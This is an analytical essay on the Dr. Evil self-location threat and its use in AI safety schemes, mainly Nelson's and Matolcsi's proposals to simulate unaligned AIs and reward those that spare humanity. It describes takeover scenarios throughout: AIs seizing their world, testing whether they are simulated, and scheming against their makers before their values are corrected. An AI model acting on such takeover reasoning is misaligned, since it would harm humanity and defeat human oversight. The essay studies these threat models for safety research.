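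Dave also has less reason than Dr. Evil to believe what he reads. It is hard to see how an AI could learn enough about his brain through a text terminal to copy it, though Armstrong also asks readers to consider an AI they know to be trustworthy. If Dave thinks there is a 1% chance that the three million copies exist, INDIFFERENCE doesn't determine how likely he is to be one of them, because it applies only to comparisons between instances in the same world.

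*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) makes this point about the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, a woman wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and on the second waking she doesn't remember the first. All three possible wakings feel the same, but the principle by itself doesn't make them equally likely.

If Dave keeps his credence that the copies exist at 1%, his probability of being a copy cannot exceed 1%, however many copies the AI says it has. A selfish Dave would then compare a 1% risk of a thousand terrible years with the near-certain loss of fifty good ones, and he might sensibly refuse. If he instead weights each possible world by the number of Daves in it, as in the calculation about Ines and the prankster, he should be more than 99.99% confident that he is a copy. Elga's own answer to Sleeping Beauty, that she should be only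 one-third confident of heads, is closer to this weighting. Weighting worlds this way makes people very easy to threaten, because a large enough number of claimed copies can outweigh almost any doubt that they exist.

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that he would always reset such an AI, so one that could predict him would see no point in making the threat. This argument is about what policy to have, and it does not affect Elga's account of what Dave should believe.

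### Objections to indifference

The case for complying requires the reader of the letter to have a reasonably definite probability of being a copy. Weatherson denies that the reader has one, because he thinks that not knowing whether one is the original or a copy is a case of uncertainty rather than risk. Someone watching a fair roulette wheel faces risk, since they don't know where the ball will land but have good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, since nobody has comparable grounds for putting a number on it.

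Weatherson proposes representing such a belief by a range of probabilities instead. Al can treat the two hypotheses alike by giving both the range from 40% to 60%, 20% to 80%, or even 0 to 100%, so symmetry alone doesn't require giving each exactly 50%.

Weatherson's objection helps Dr. Evil most when the threat is mild. Surrender is better when his probability of being the original is below *T*/(*T* + *c*). In the prison example, this threshold is 2/32, or 6.25%. With 20 duplicates, INDIFFERENCE gives him a probability of 4.8%, just below the threshold. A range from 2% to 10% would include the threshold and leave him without an answer. But if the torture were as bad as losing 300 good years, the threshold would be about 91%. Even with one duplicate, a range from 20% to 80% would then favor surrender, and only a range extending above the threshold would avoid that result.

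Weatherson also objects to the Coma step with an example about a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. She is one-sixth confident that the die landed on two, and has no definite opinion about whether horse two will win. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win next door. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, and Weatherson thinks her precise opinion about the die should become as vague as her opinion about the horse. When Al wakes in Coma, he similarly learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. If he has no definite opinion about who he is, he should no longer have a definite opinion about the coin.

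Defenders of precise probabilities find this hard to accept. Al knows the coin's chance, and he knows before he goes to sleep that whoever wakes will no longer have a precise opinion about it. It seems odd for information to make someone's opinion about a coin less precise no matter how the coin landed. Weatherson would say the imprecision is appropriate, because Al's evidence now connects the coin to something he knows nothing about.

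Another of Weatherson's arguments involves a number of copies that may grow without limit. Dr. Evil rolls a die and will torture Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he makes two duplicates of Odysseus and rolls again. If this roll is a six, he tortures both duplicates. If not, he makes two duplicates of each, and so on. Each Odysseus seems to have a one in six chance of torture. But Dr. Evil tortures the only Odysseus if the process stops after one roll, 2 of the 3 if it stops after two, and 4 of the 7 if it stops after three. The fraction is always more than half, so INDIFFERENCE seems to imply that Odysseus should expect torture.

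A defender of INDIFFERENCE can avoid the contradiction only by denying that a proposition must be more than 50% likely if it would be more than 50% likely given any particular number of duplicates. Having to deny this counts against the principle, though Weatherson admits that such cases don't refute it outright. They also seem a weak reason for Dr. Evil to go ahead with his bomb, since he knows he has only one duplicate.

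Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, find a different fault in the Coma step, which is that it assumes what Elga wants to prove. Suppose that Al would wake in Toss and Duplication 80% confident that he is Al. His credences are then 0.08 for HA, 0.02 for HD, 0.72 for TA and 0.18 for TD. In Coma he learns that HA or TD is true, so his credence in heads should become 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. Waking up does tell him something about the coin, because he thinks he is probably Al, and Al wakes only if it landed heads. In general, if his credence that he is Al is *a*, the calculation gives

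P(H given HA or TD) = 0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)]

which equals 0.1 only when *a* is one half. (It is also 0.1 for no other value between 0 and 1, so nothing short of equal credence will do.) Pryor's compromise turns out to be perfectly consistent. An Al who is 55% confident that he is Al should wake in Coma about 12% confident of heads.

In correspondence, Elga answered that the argument isn't circular if one accepts claim 3 as a premise because it is plausible without support from INDIFFERENCE. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo agree about the logic but don't find the claim plausible on its own. This seems to leave Elga with an appeal to intuition instead of the proof he had hoped for. But Azhar and colleagues still think that equal credence is a reasonable default when there is no reason to favor either hypothesis, and that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his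 plans.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and denies that rationality requires any particular credence here. When someone wonders what time she woke up, a physical process determined the answer, and her credences can reflect what she knows about that process. But no process assigns a person to be either Dr. Evil or Dup. There are physical facts about each man, and no further fact for a probability to measure. Adlam argues that when people bet on such questions, their credences simply express their practical goals.

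The compliance threshold fits Adlam's view well. If we add up the losses to every instance, the total is *nT* if they all refuse and *c* if they all surrender, so we get the same rule without asking how likely anyone is to be a copy. On Adlam's view, a Dr. Evil who gives equal credence to being each instance acts as if they all mattered to him equally, and one who remains certain that he is the original acts as if only the man on the moon mattered. Neither is making a mistake about the evidence. Elga could reply that Dup cannot make himself safe by deciding to care only about somebody else, because the pain will still be his. Adlam's account at least explains why two sensible people could agree about every fact in the letter and act differently.

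A more recent alternative keeps probabilities but makes them unequal. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, worry that indifference leads too easily to skepticism. If good science one day predicts huge numbers of simulated people with experiences like ours, under indifference we would have to reject the science or conclude that we are deluded. They therefore examine a rule that gives less weight to instances who are massively deceived, as Dup presumably is when he thinks he is on the moon. With a discount factor of 0.1, each deceived instance gets a tenth of the weight of an undeceived one in the same world.

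For Dr. Evil, a discount factor of *d* changes the threshold to *dnT* > *c*. In the prison example, the Defense Force would need more than 150 duplicates instead of more than 15. This would be inconvenient, but a simulator who can easily make duplicates could make more.

The bias also has strange consequences for ordinary chances. Suppose that one undeceived person lives on Monday, and that a fair coin decides whether the only person who lives on Tuesday is deceived (heads) or undeceived (tails). Suppose also that heads and tails are equally likely given that it is Monday, and that a deceived person counts for a tenth as much as an undeceived one. The heads world then has a total weight of 1.1 and the tails world has 2, so before considering any evidence about one's own situation, one should be only about 35% confident that a fair coin lands heads. Dogramaci and colleagues present this as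 a puzzle for the biased view and point out that rejecting indifference creates problems much like those in Sleeping Beauty.

### The brain race

Elga is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion. If INDIFFERENCE is right, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats in his battlestation, each in the same subjective state as his own and facing torture if it ever surrendered. When he read the letter, he would be confident that he was one of those brains, and he would refuse. The Defense Force could have anticipated this and made thousands of brains that it would torture for refusing, and Dr. Evil could have made millions of his own. Elga doesn't like the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race".

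One might object that Dr. Evil can't use this defense, because if he trusts his memory of building the brains, he should also trust that he is the person who built them. Elga answers, as before, that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil built the brains, but each brain has the same memory.

We can add Dr. Evil's brains to the threshold. If there are *m* of them, and the torture each faces is also a loss of *T*, the total loss from surrendering rises to *c* + *mT*, while the loss from refusing is still *nT*. He should comply only if *n* − *m* is greater than *c*/*T*. In the prison example, the Defense Force must have at least 16 more brains than he does, whether he has none or ten million. When the numbers are large, the side with more computing power wins, and what the parties want hardly matters. Later writers have studied this kind of competition between simulators.

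Weatherson points out that the exact wording of INDIFFERENCE would give Dr. Evil a much easier defense, because the principle compares only completely specific predicaments. Suppose someone tells him about a new element whose half-life could be any number between one and two nanoseconds, with no value more likely than another. A completely specific predicament includes the exact half-life, so each one has a probability of zero. He can then be certain that he is on the moon and still give similar predicaments equal credence. Weatherson concludes that Elga needs a slightly stronger principle, under which the race resumes.

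The brain race doesn't prove that INDIFFERENCE is false, because a true principle could have unpleasant results in a world where people can copy minds. But the race happens only because Dr. Evil is willing to let the copies influence him. Elga asks what Dr. Evil should believe and do once the letter has arrived, not what policy would have kept anyone from sending it. Before any letter comes, Dr. Evil resolves in a speech to ignore whatever duplicates people make of him, and Elga treats this only as a mistake about evidence. But if the Defense Force had known that he would keep this resolution and launch the bomb whatever the letter said, it would have gained nothing by creating Dup and would have had little reason to write to him.

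## The view that the proposal is a fair trade

The Philosophy Defense Force relied on Dr. Evil's fear of torture. Some writers on AI safety think that a simulator with enough resources could get what it wants by offering a reward instead, and that an agent would have as much reason to accept this as any other good bargain. Their idea developed from Nelson's 2007 plan, although he called it deterrence.

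### From deterrence to cooperation

Nelson imagines two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI that wants only to calculate a quantity *C* to 400 decimal places and will turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do it. Nelson promises that in the first future he will have the friendly AI recreate the rogue one, with the same goals and observations, and run the copy until it is about to decide whether to destroy humanity. If the copy decides not to, he will let it calculate *C* in some harmless way. Otherwise he will shut it down. The rogue AI in the second future has read this promise on the internet and can't tell whether it is the original or the copy.

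Pulling the plug, which Nelson describes as a punishment, takes nothing from an AI that only wants someone to calculate *C*. If he had promised nothing, nobody would have calculated *C* in the friendly future, and nobody does if the copy refuses and he unplugs it. Suppose the two futures are equally likely, and the rogue AI has a 99% chance of finishing if it uses the whole Earth and a 95% chance if it doesn't. If there is no promise, or the AI refuses, the chance that anyone calculates *C* is 0.5 × 99%, or 49.5%. If the AI accepts, and the copy is certain to finish, the chance is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 100%, or 97.5%. So *a* > *n* = *r*, and the promise is a trade, at least for an AI that doesn't mind being switched off.

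Other contributors to the mailing list, including one who posted as Norman Noman, reworked the plan into a form of cooperation. In their version, rogue and friendly AIs simulate one another, and the rogue AI spares humanity in the future it controls in exchange for friendly AIs doing its calculation in the futures they control. Nelson had counted on making his promise before the rogue AI existed, but in this version nobody gains by moving first.

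Nelson himself later wrote about what people could offer. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), a list on his blog of ways the plan might fail, includes the case where the AI gains less than it loses by changing its behavior. His example is an AI that values resources linearly, so that a planet is worth the same to it however many it already has, and that loses a significant minimum amount by making even a tiny concession. With such an AI, he writes, "we will be unable to cooperate at all." The list also includes an AI that regards the plan as coercion and, as a matter of policy, ignores it or retaliates.

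He had already left the terms blank in his "Open Promise" of November 2007, in which people promise to ask a future AI which promise they should have made, and then to keep that one. The promise must use no more than 0.00001 of their resources and must improve humanity's prospects by at least the same factor, for example by lowering the chance of its destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%. It also can't require anything that people at the time consider blatantly unethical, so torture would be ruled out if they had rules against hurting simulated beings.

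### Matolcsi's scheme

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* turns this into a detailed plan. Suppose humanity solves alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers want, and settles a large part of the universe with the help of superintelligent AI. Matolcsi proposes that humanity then spend a small fraction of its resources simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations must be good enough to fool an AI that is only just able to take over its world and hasn't yet built much smarter successors. If computer simulations aren't convincing, the simulators could let life evolve on real planets under fake stars and watch with tiny robots.

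When an AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators check whether it follows what Matolcsi calls the approved behavior. The AI should stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It should then rewrite its own code so that it never harms them and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only as needed to keep them from wiping themselves out.

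The AI has to rewrite itself before it becomes smart enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, because an AI that already knew it was in base reality would have no reason to agree. It can then conquer the rest of its universe. As it does, it will become more and more confident that nobody is simulating it, since simulating so much would take a great deal of computing power, but by then it will no longer be able to change its mind about the people on Earth.

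Matolcsi gives a rough list of what he would pay if he were running the simulations.

| What the simulated AI does | What it gets in the real universe |
|---|---|
| Leaves people unharmed and free | 10 planets |
| Also improves Earth in ways that its inhabitants don't object to | Up to 10 more planets |
| Kills some people while taking over, then leaves the rest free | 10 planets less a deduction for each death, but at least 2 |
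| Kills everyone physically but runs their minds on computers | 2 planets |
| Harms people needlessly, or first tests whether it is in a simulation | At best, a server to run on |

On its own, the list would reward AIs for seizing power. Matolcsi therefore adds that if an AI could have schemed against its makers but let them correct its values instead, it should do at least as well as the best-behaved AIs that took over. The simulators would save a copy of the AI from before its values changed and revive it outside the simulation.

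Some AIs would want things that it would be wrong to give them. If an AI loved hunting foxes, he would offer it 30 planets instead of 10, on condition that it hunt robots that feel nothing. He admits that there may be no acceptable deal with some AIs.

The plan is meant to influence AIs that nobody is simulating. An AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't rule out being in one of the simulations, so it should behave as if the offer might apply to it. For the plan to work, the AI must believe that people in more fortunate worlds would make the offer, and Matolcsi says he published the plan mainly to give future AIs evidence of this. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, which discusses Nelson's idea under the name "Rolf Nelson's attack", addresses the AI directly. It argues that the AI is probably inside a simulation with an unknown number of levels, and that the simulators are testing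 how kindly it treats humans.

### The safeguards against making a threat

In the comments under his post, Matolcsi repeatedly denies that he is threatening anyone. He says he would not torture an AI that refuses, or destroy paperclips to upset one that loves them. The simulators would stop the AI from doing further harm and then, most likely, let it live quietly on its server.

He also proposes that anyone who runs simulations should ensure that every being they create is eventually glad to have existed. The simulated humans could be unconscious imitations, or actors controlled from outside. If the AI would notice the difference, the humans could instead be real people who later get an afterlife good enough to make up for what they suffered. The AI can't be an unconscious imitation, because if simulators never ran conscious AIs, a conscious AI in base reality could work out that it wasn't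 in a simulation. Simulators therefore have to create a being that may be able to suffer, and Matolcsi thinks they would owe it a good life even if it refused the proposal.

He gives a second motive for this generosity in a footnote to his separate terms for AIs that want only to survive. He wants an AI to benefit from being created whatever it does, partly for moral reasons and partly because "I want our bargaining not to be categorized as threats for decision theory purposes."

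An AI might be constantly miserable and still not want to be shut down, because it longs to turn the universe into paperclips. Under this rule, Matolcsi would never simulate such an AI. If people accidentally built one in base reality, it could infer that it wasn't in one of his simulations and that it could kill everyone without losing anything. He accepts this risk, mostly for moral reasons. He also finds it plausible that a miserable AI would see the creation of miserable copies as a threat and refuse to give in to it.

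An AI in a simulation could exploit the rule by creating a miserable being to see whether anyone stepped in. Matolcsi would step in, and might then withhold the server, but he would still not punish the AI. Losing the server matters little to an AI that only wants paperclips, because it has as many real paperclips as if nobody had simulated it.

One commenter questions whether the trade is fair because the simulators know which AIs are simulated and the AIs don't. If someone tosses a fair coin, looks at it, and then invites you to bet on heads at 99 to 1, you would be wise to decline. But a cheat offers that bet only when he knows he will win, whereas the simulators know they will lose on every AI they simulate, since they give up ten real planets to save a simulated one. They gain only in the worlds where an AI has taken over, and those worlds contain no simulators who could exploit knowing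 more than the AI.

The plan still involves some deception. Matolcsi suggests that simulators could tamper with an AI's thinking so that it underestimates how often civilizations solve alignment. An AI in base reality would then have reason to distrust its own estimate if that estimate were very low. He is unsure whether this would be ethical. It would also weaken his claim to be offering a fair trade, because the AI could no longer judge whether the offer was good. Another commenter warns that adult superintelligences would probably retaliate against anyone who fooled young ones.

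### What each side gains

Suppose an AI values each additional planet equally, wherever it is. By sparing Earth, it gives up one planet if it is in base reality and gains ten if it is in a simulation. If the probability that it is in a simulation is *p*, it does better by sparing Earth when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11, about 9%.

We can also compare policies without asking where the AI is. Suppose there are 100 worlds of equal measure. People solve alignment in 10 of them, and an AI of this kind takes over in the other 90. Each of the 10 successful civilizations simulates five AIs and gives them ten planets each. If the AIs all refuse, they keep 90 Earths and get nothing in the other worlds, as if nobody had thought of the scheme. If they accept, they give up the 90 Earths and receive 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 planets, a net gain of 410, so again *a* > *n* = *r*. One simulation in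 each successful world would have been just enough, because the AIs would have received 100 planets.

For this AI, the number of simulations matters only because it affects the total payment. Matolcsi still wants many simulations, in case the first AI to take over doesn't reason this way and is swayed by the probability that it is a copy. It is a separate question whether simulators could predict what the AI will do without running copies.

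The humans in the example give up 500 planets and save 90 Earths, or about five and a half planets for each Earth. The scheme works only because some people value an inhabited Earth far more than an ordinary planet, while to the AI it is one planet among billions. Matolcsi concedes that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who would rather fill all those planets with happy lives. He has some sympathy with total utilitarianism, but he also doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed.

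Soares objected that the survivors might prefer to keep their planets, since one big universe is probably more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi answers that not everyone has to agree, because the people who care about the other Earths could use their own shares. He adds that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children, but would not give up a billionth of the future to prevent it, should admit that the children were never their main concern.

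Ten planets may be far too little, because the AI also loses time if it spares Earth. Turning all of Earth into a factory might be the quickest way to start colonizing space. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that with each year of delay about three galaxies move permanently out of reach, roughly one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If aliens are also expanding toward the AI, Matolcsi estimates that it would lose at most one part in 100 million per year of delay, which is still far more than ten planets.

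Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the comments, therefore states the offer in fractions of a universe. He supposes two universes of equal measure, one controlled by an AI and the other by humans. Keeping people alive and happy takes less than 1/100 million of the AI's universe, and in return the AI receives 1/million of the humans' universe. It ends up with about 1 + 1/million universes instead of 1, and it receives at least a hundred times what it gives up. It would still break even if the humans' universe had only a hundredth of the measure of its own.

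Greenblatt thinks that a much smaller payment would probably be enough for an AI that is already in control. But he expects that changing how an AI takes over would require a much larger one, especially if the AI is racing against other AIs and can't delay. Matolcsi agrees that his offer probably wouldn't stop an AI from using weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chances of winning, because the planets it would lose for the deaths are trivial compared with a universe.

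### The scheme as insurance

After reading the comments, Matolcsi wrote that he would now put more emphasis on describing the scheme as insurance. A young civilization about to build advanced AI doesn't know whether it will keep control. It would gladly give up a small share of its future if things go well, in return for being spared if they don't. The civilizations that succeed give that share to the AIs that defeated the others.

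Greenblatt illustrates this with three planets of equal measure. Each planet's civilization thinks it has a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, independently of the others, and would trade up to a thousandth of its resources to avoid being killed. Without a deal, each civilization has a 50% chance of dying. If those that keep control always make this trade, nobody dies unless all three lose control, which has a probability of 12.5%.

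The benefit is smaller if the civilizations tend to fail together. Suppose alignment is either easy, so that each civilization has a 90% chance of solving it, or hard, so that each has a 10% chance, and nobody knows which. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the probability that all three fail is now 0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36.5%. The title of a 2025 forum post, *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?*, suggests that the members of a pool could choose their approach to alignment by lot, which would make them less likely to make the same mistake.

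A larger pool would also help, as long as enough civilizations succeed even when alignment is hard. Greenblatt expects that even if alignment is quite hard, more than one in a thousand of the civilizations that now look about as competent as ours would succeed. If exactly one in a thousand did, each survivor would have to cover 999 failures. At 1/100 million of a universe per failure, that is about 1/100,000 of the survivor's resources, before adding anything to make the offer attractive. Soares thinks it quite possible that nearly all of these civilizations would fail.

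Soares's other objection is that competent civilizations will leave the insurance pool, just as people wouldn't share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumor. A competent civilization that thinks a little longer about its chances will see that it doesn't need the incompetent ones, and any help it gives them will be charity. Greenblatt replies that the smoker could have joined at age ten, before he started smoking. Civilizations that are still unsure of their competence are in the same position as the child, and all of them would prefer a binding deal to one that members can leave once they learn they are competent.

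Nobody can sign such a deal, so this reply works only if agents choose as if they had signed it. A policy-based agent may do so, just as the policy-based traveler pays the driver after he has rescued her. But Soares doubts that even these agents should promise to ignore what they know about their own competence, and compares the deal to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. Another commenter answers that an AI making the payments long after its civilization has succeeded could set aside this one fact without reasoning any worse. This commenter gives some form of insurance about a 30% chance of saving a substantial part of humanity, if AI takes over and nothing that takes fewer resources saves it first.

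A causal agent that has won has no such reason to keep its side of the trade, and can be trusted only as far as it feels bound by its word. One commenter compares Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replies that he is asking for about a hundred-millionth of the money, and that an adult might well honor a solemn childhood vow of that size. After others warned him against binding himself to a kind of trade that nobody yet understands, he limited his pledge. If humanity wins, he will advocate the scheme and contribute resources to it, provided that it requires few resources and no serious new objection has come up.

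### Whether the payment reaches the right AIs

Even if humanity's survivors were generous, they might exist in too few branches to matter. Soares points out that the outcome may already be nearly settled, though we don't know which way, so a 20% credence that humanity will succeed doesn't mean that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that quantum physics produces from the present moment. If it would take 75 lucky quantum coin flips to save a doomed world, its surviving branches have about 1/(4 × 10²²) of the total measure, and all the matter in them wouldn't be enough to trade for a single star.

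Matolcsi asks why we should count only the branches that split off today, since people in a branch that split off 200 years ago could run the same simulations. Greenblatt argues that 35 years is enough to rule out Soares's figure. If Soares's work has lowered the risk by even one in ten billion, and quantum chance decided whether someone like him was born, then the surviving branches must have at least about a ten-billionth of the measure. That is vastly more than Soares's figure, but it is only a lower bound, and survivors with just that much could not supply the 1/100 million that the deal requires even if they gave up everything. Soares agrees that over 50 years, 75 coin flips could very likely have changed the outcome, because different people would have been born.

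He also objected that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to compensate. One AI might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. A commenter calculates that if it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities, far too many for any civilization to satisfy them all. Matolcsi answers that each civilization can pick a few AIs at random by simulating how AIs come about. If a given AI takes over in a tiny fraction of worlds, simulators elsewhere will pick it in about the same fraction of cases, so it can expect a fair share of the compensation.

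The most developed form of Soares's objection was about entropy, which here measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. A distribution with *N* extra bits of entropy is spread over about 2^*N* times as many possibilities. He compared the simulators to someone trying to reconstruct a gas that was once compressed into the corner of a box. That person could easily describe a plausible current arrangement of the particles, but almost none of the plausible arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backward, so almost none could have come from there. Similarly, the simulators could easily invent plausible AIs, but hardly any of them would be AIs that physics produces.

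If the simulators' guesses had 50 extra bits of entropy, only about one in 10¹⁵ of the AIs they rewarded would correspond to a real one. Soares thought 50 bits was generous and 1,000 was quite possible. An AI that understood this would be almost certain it was not in a simulation.

Matolcsi replied with an example with only two AIs. One wants paperclips and lives in base reality. The other wants corkscrews, and aliens in a distant galaxy are simulating it. God tells both of them that one is simulated, and that the simulated one will get ten real planets if it gives up a planet. Neither can tell which it is, so by giving up a planet each can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets. The aliens have saved a planet in base reality without knowing anything about the AI that controls it.

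Soares objected that the argument depended on God's announcement, since a real AI would have to estimate for itself how likely it was to be simulated. Matolcsi answered that the AI would find it just as hard as the simulators do to work out which worlds physics produces. Suppose that half of all civilizations solve alignment, and that each of these simulates two AIs. There are then two simulated AIs for every AI in base reality, so a young AI that knows only this should be two-thirds confident that it is simulated. The details it notices about its world, such as the strength of gravity and the number of eyes its makers have, shouldn't change its mind unless it can tell that they are more common in real worlds than in simulated ones.

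Neither persuaded the other in the comments, and Matolcsi then proposed a $100 bet, to be decided by a panel of judges. While they were working out the terms in private, Soares changed his mind and announced in the thread that this part of his argument had been "straightforwardly incorrect". He accepted that simulators could find an AI that physics really produces by waiting until some nearby species was about to launch a dangerous one and using that as their sample. He also accepted that even simulators who guess badly could make an offer worth taking. AIs that accept such offers end up controlling more of reality overall, as long as the simulations are convincing and the AIs in them don't differ predictably in their values from real ones.

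Soares's concession was narrow. When another commenter tried to revive the argument, he agreed that the entropy problem still makes it hard in practice to convince a superintelligence that it might be simulated. He also still thought the simulations were unnecessary. If simulators can find nearby species in trouble, they could introduce themselves to the AI that has taken over, buy its makers from it for one star, and give the makers another star to live on. Some buyers might give humans a pleasant future, but others might want them for their own purposes, and Soares thinks people who expect such a sale should expect a strange outcome rather than a nice one. Matolcsi would still run some simulations to help people whose AI finds no aliens within reach.

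### Karma Tests

Another forum post from 2025, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations motivates strong agents to protect weak agents*, extends the idea from AIs and humans to strong and weak agents in general. A strong agent that treats weaker ones harshly receives less than one that protects them, but the simulators do not punish it heavily.

Whether such a test is a trade depends on what "less" is measured against. Suppose that a strong agent would have 100 units of whatever it wants without any tests, and would have to give up 5 to protect the weak. If the simulators give 15 units to agents that protect the weak and nothing to harsh agents, a protector ends up with 110 and a harsh agent with 100, so the test is a trade. If they also take 10 from harsh agents, a harsh agent ends up with 90 and the test is a throffer. If they take 10 from harsh agents but don't reward protectors,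 a protector ends up with 95 and a harsh agent with 90. The proposal is then a threat, even though the punishment is light, because both are worse off than they would be without the test.

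## The view that it is a threat to be ignored

Soares thinks the simulations add nothing to Matolcsi's offer, however generous the terms. In several comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he argues that this holds whatever the AI wants. If it wants the world to be a certain way, it has no reason to care how many copies of it exist, and only what it is offered in exchange can influence it. If it wants good experiences for itself, it does care about the copies, but creating them is then a threat, and "sane reasoners ignore that sort of threat." The scheme would still work on an AI that cared about its copies and gave in anyway, but Soares thinks giving in would be a mistake, and that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably makes it.

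### Why the copies drop out of the calculation

In Soares's main example, an AI that wants to fill as much of reality as possible with tiny molecular spirals has taken over its world. Humanity has survived in only one branch in a billion, which Soares thinks is a generous estimate. The survivors run a trillion convincing simulations of the AI. Weighted by measure, there are 1,000 simulated instances for each one in base reality, so the odds seem to be 1,000 to 1 that the AI is simulated.

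Suppose the AI must either take the universe in front of it or leave that universe alone and accept whatever the simulators give it. If its policy is to take the universe, it gets very nearly a whole universe's worth of spirals, but if its policy is to hold back, it gets at most a billionth of that, even if the survivors give it everything they have. Soares points out that the AI can work this out without considering where it really is.

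It would reach the same answer if it did ask. Let *m* be the measure of the survivors' branch relative to the AI's own, *k* the number of copies, and *P* the total payment, which the survivors divide equally among the copies that comply. Let *c* be what an AI in base reality loses by complying. The odds that the AI is a copy are *mk* to 1, and a copy earns *P*/*k*. If the AI values each planet equally, complying is better when

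*mk* × *P*/*k* > *c*, or simply *mP* > *c*

and the number of copies cancels out. With a trillion copies, the AI is about 99.9% confident that it will be paid, but the payment is at most a trillionth of a universe. It is giving up a 0.1% chance of a whole universe, which is worth a billion times more.

Soares had only skimmed the proposal when he wrote this. Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi asks the AI to give up only one planet, and Soares added a correction to his comment, accepting that this makes the deal worthwhile. In the formula, *c* falls from a universe to a planet, so the survivors must give up more than a billion planets in total. Even if the AI had to give up a whole star system to spare Earth, a billion star systems would be only about 10⁻¹⁵ of the reachable universe, based on a rough figure in Soares's 2022 essay.

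Soares later stated the condition generally. If humanity survives in 1/*X* of reality and offers 1/*Y* of its universe, the AI gains by accepting when 1/(*XY*) of a universe is more than it would give up to preserve the humans. By this test, the one-in-a-billion survivors could compensate the AI for a planet, but not for the hundred-millionth of a universe it might lose through a year's delay.

After the correction, he still held that running simulations, and running more of them, added nothing to the proposal. The cancellation of *k* supports this claim for any AI that values planets equally.

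If only the payment counts, the survivors are competing with other bidders, who may offer more. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that would turn its last two planets into paperclips if the AI in this branch turned its last planet into staples. Matolcsi doubts that many others would bid for Earth in particular, since few of them have anything there they want to protect.

### Why the copies can be a threat

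An AI that cares about its own experiences is different, because it cares how many instances of it there are and how they fare. Matolcsi proposes separate terms for AIs that want only to survive, to protect their reward signal, or to complete some large but limited task. He thinks people can ask more of these AIs, because they have little use for a whole universe. Under his terms, such an AI should build a successor that shares human values, include a safeguard that makes the successor protect the original AI, and hand over power.

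A simulated AI that does all this is guaranteed to survive indefinitely, or to complete its task. One that merely leaves people safe and free has a 50% chance, decided by a coin toss. One that refuses to cooperate and harms people needlessly has at most a 25% chance, and otherwise the simulators turn it off.

Suppose that, weighted by measure, there are nine simulated instances for each AI in base reality. Without the scheme, only the AI in base reality would exist, and we can assume it is certain to survive because it has taken over the world. If it hands power to a successor, its chance of survival drops slightly, say to 99%. The table compares the three outcomes in two ways.

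| | No simulations | AI accepts | AI refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of survival | 100% | 99.9% | 32.5% |
| Expected number of surviving instances | 1 | 9.99 | 3.25 |

An AI that cares about the average is worse off for having been simulated, whether it accepts or refuses. The simulators would also have little reason to run copies of an AI that was sure to refuse, so the proposal meets both conditions for a threat. Soares's complaint is that the AI's experiences "would be better if you never offered."

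If the AI instead wants as many instances of itself as possible to survive, it gains from the scheme even when it refuses. This fits Matolcsi's stated aim that the AI should benefit from being created whatever it does. A 25% chance of living indefinitely may well benefit the copy that gets it, since that copy would otherwise never have existed. But this doesn't reassure an AI that doesn't know which instance it is and is asking how likely it is to be switched off.

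Soares describes these preferences as weighting experiences by "degree-of-reality and count-of-instantiations", which could fit either row of the table. His verdict holds only if the preferences are something like those in the first row.

### The 2022 essay

Soares had already called a harsher version of the plan a threat in 2022. Much of his essay is a dialogue with an imaginary questioner who hopes that decision theory will save humanity from a hostile AI. The questioner first offers to run many copies of the AI and spend 1% of the universe rewarding them if the AI hands over half the universe. The AI refuses because it would get only 0.51 of a universe of paperclips instead of a whole one.

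The questioner then supposes that the AI cares only about its own sensory observations. Left alone, it would use the whole universe to keep its reward signal at 1 for as long as possible. In the few worlds where people survive, he would run a huge number of copies of the AI and set the signal to 0 for any that betrayed them. The real AI would think that it was almost certainly one of the copies, and it would hand over half the universe to be safe.

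Soares answers that this is a threat "in the technical sense", because people would be spending their own resources to make the AI worse off in the hope of changing what it does. If the AI gives in to threats, there will probably be many copies of it, with an average reward of 0.5. If it doesn't, there will very likely be one copy, and it will get a reward of 1. He is comparing average rewards, as in the first row of the table.

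The questioner objects that refusing leads to a worse result, since he would create all those copies and punish them. Soares asks why the questioner would bother. To influence this kind of AI, he would have to know for certain that it never gives in and still spend his resources on punishing it. Soares tells him "you have already lost" if he defends the threat on the grounds that it might work.

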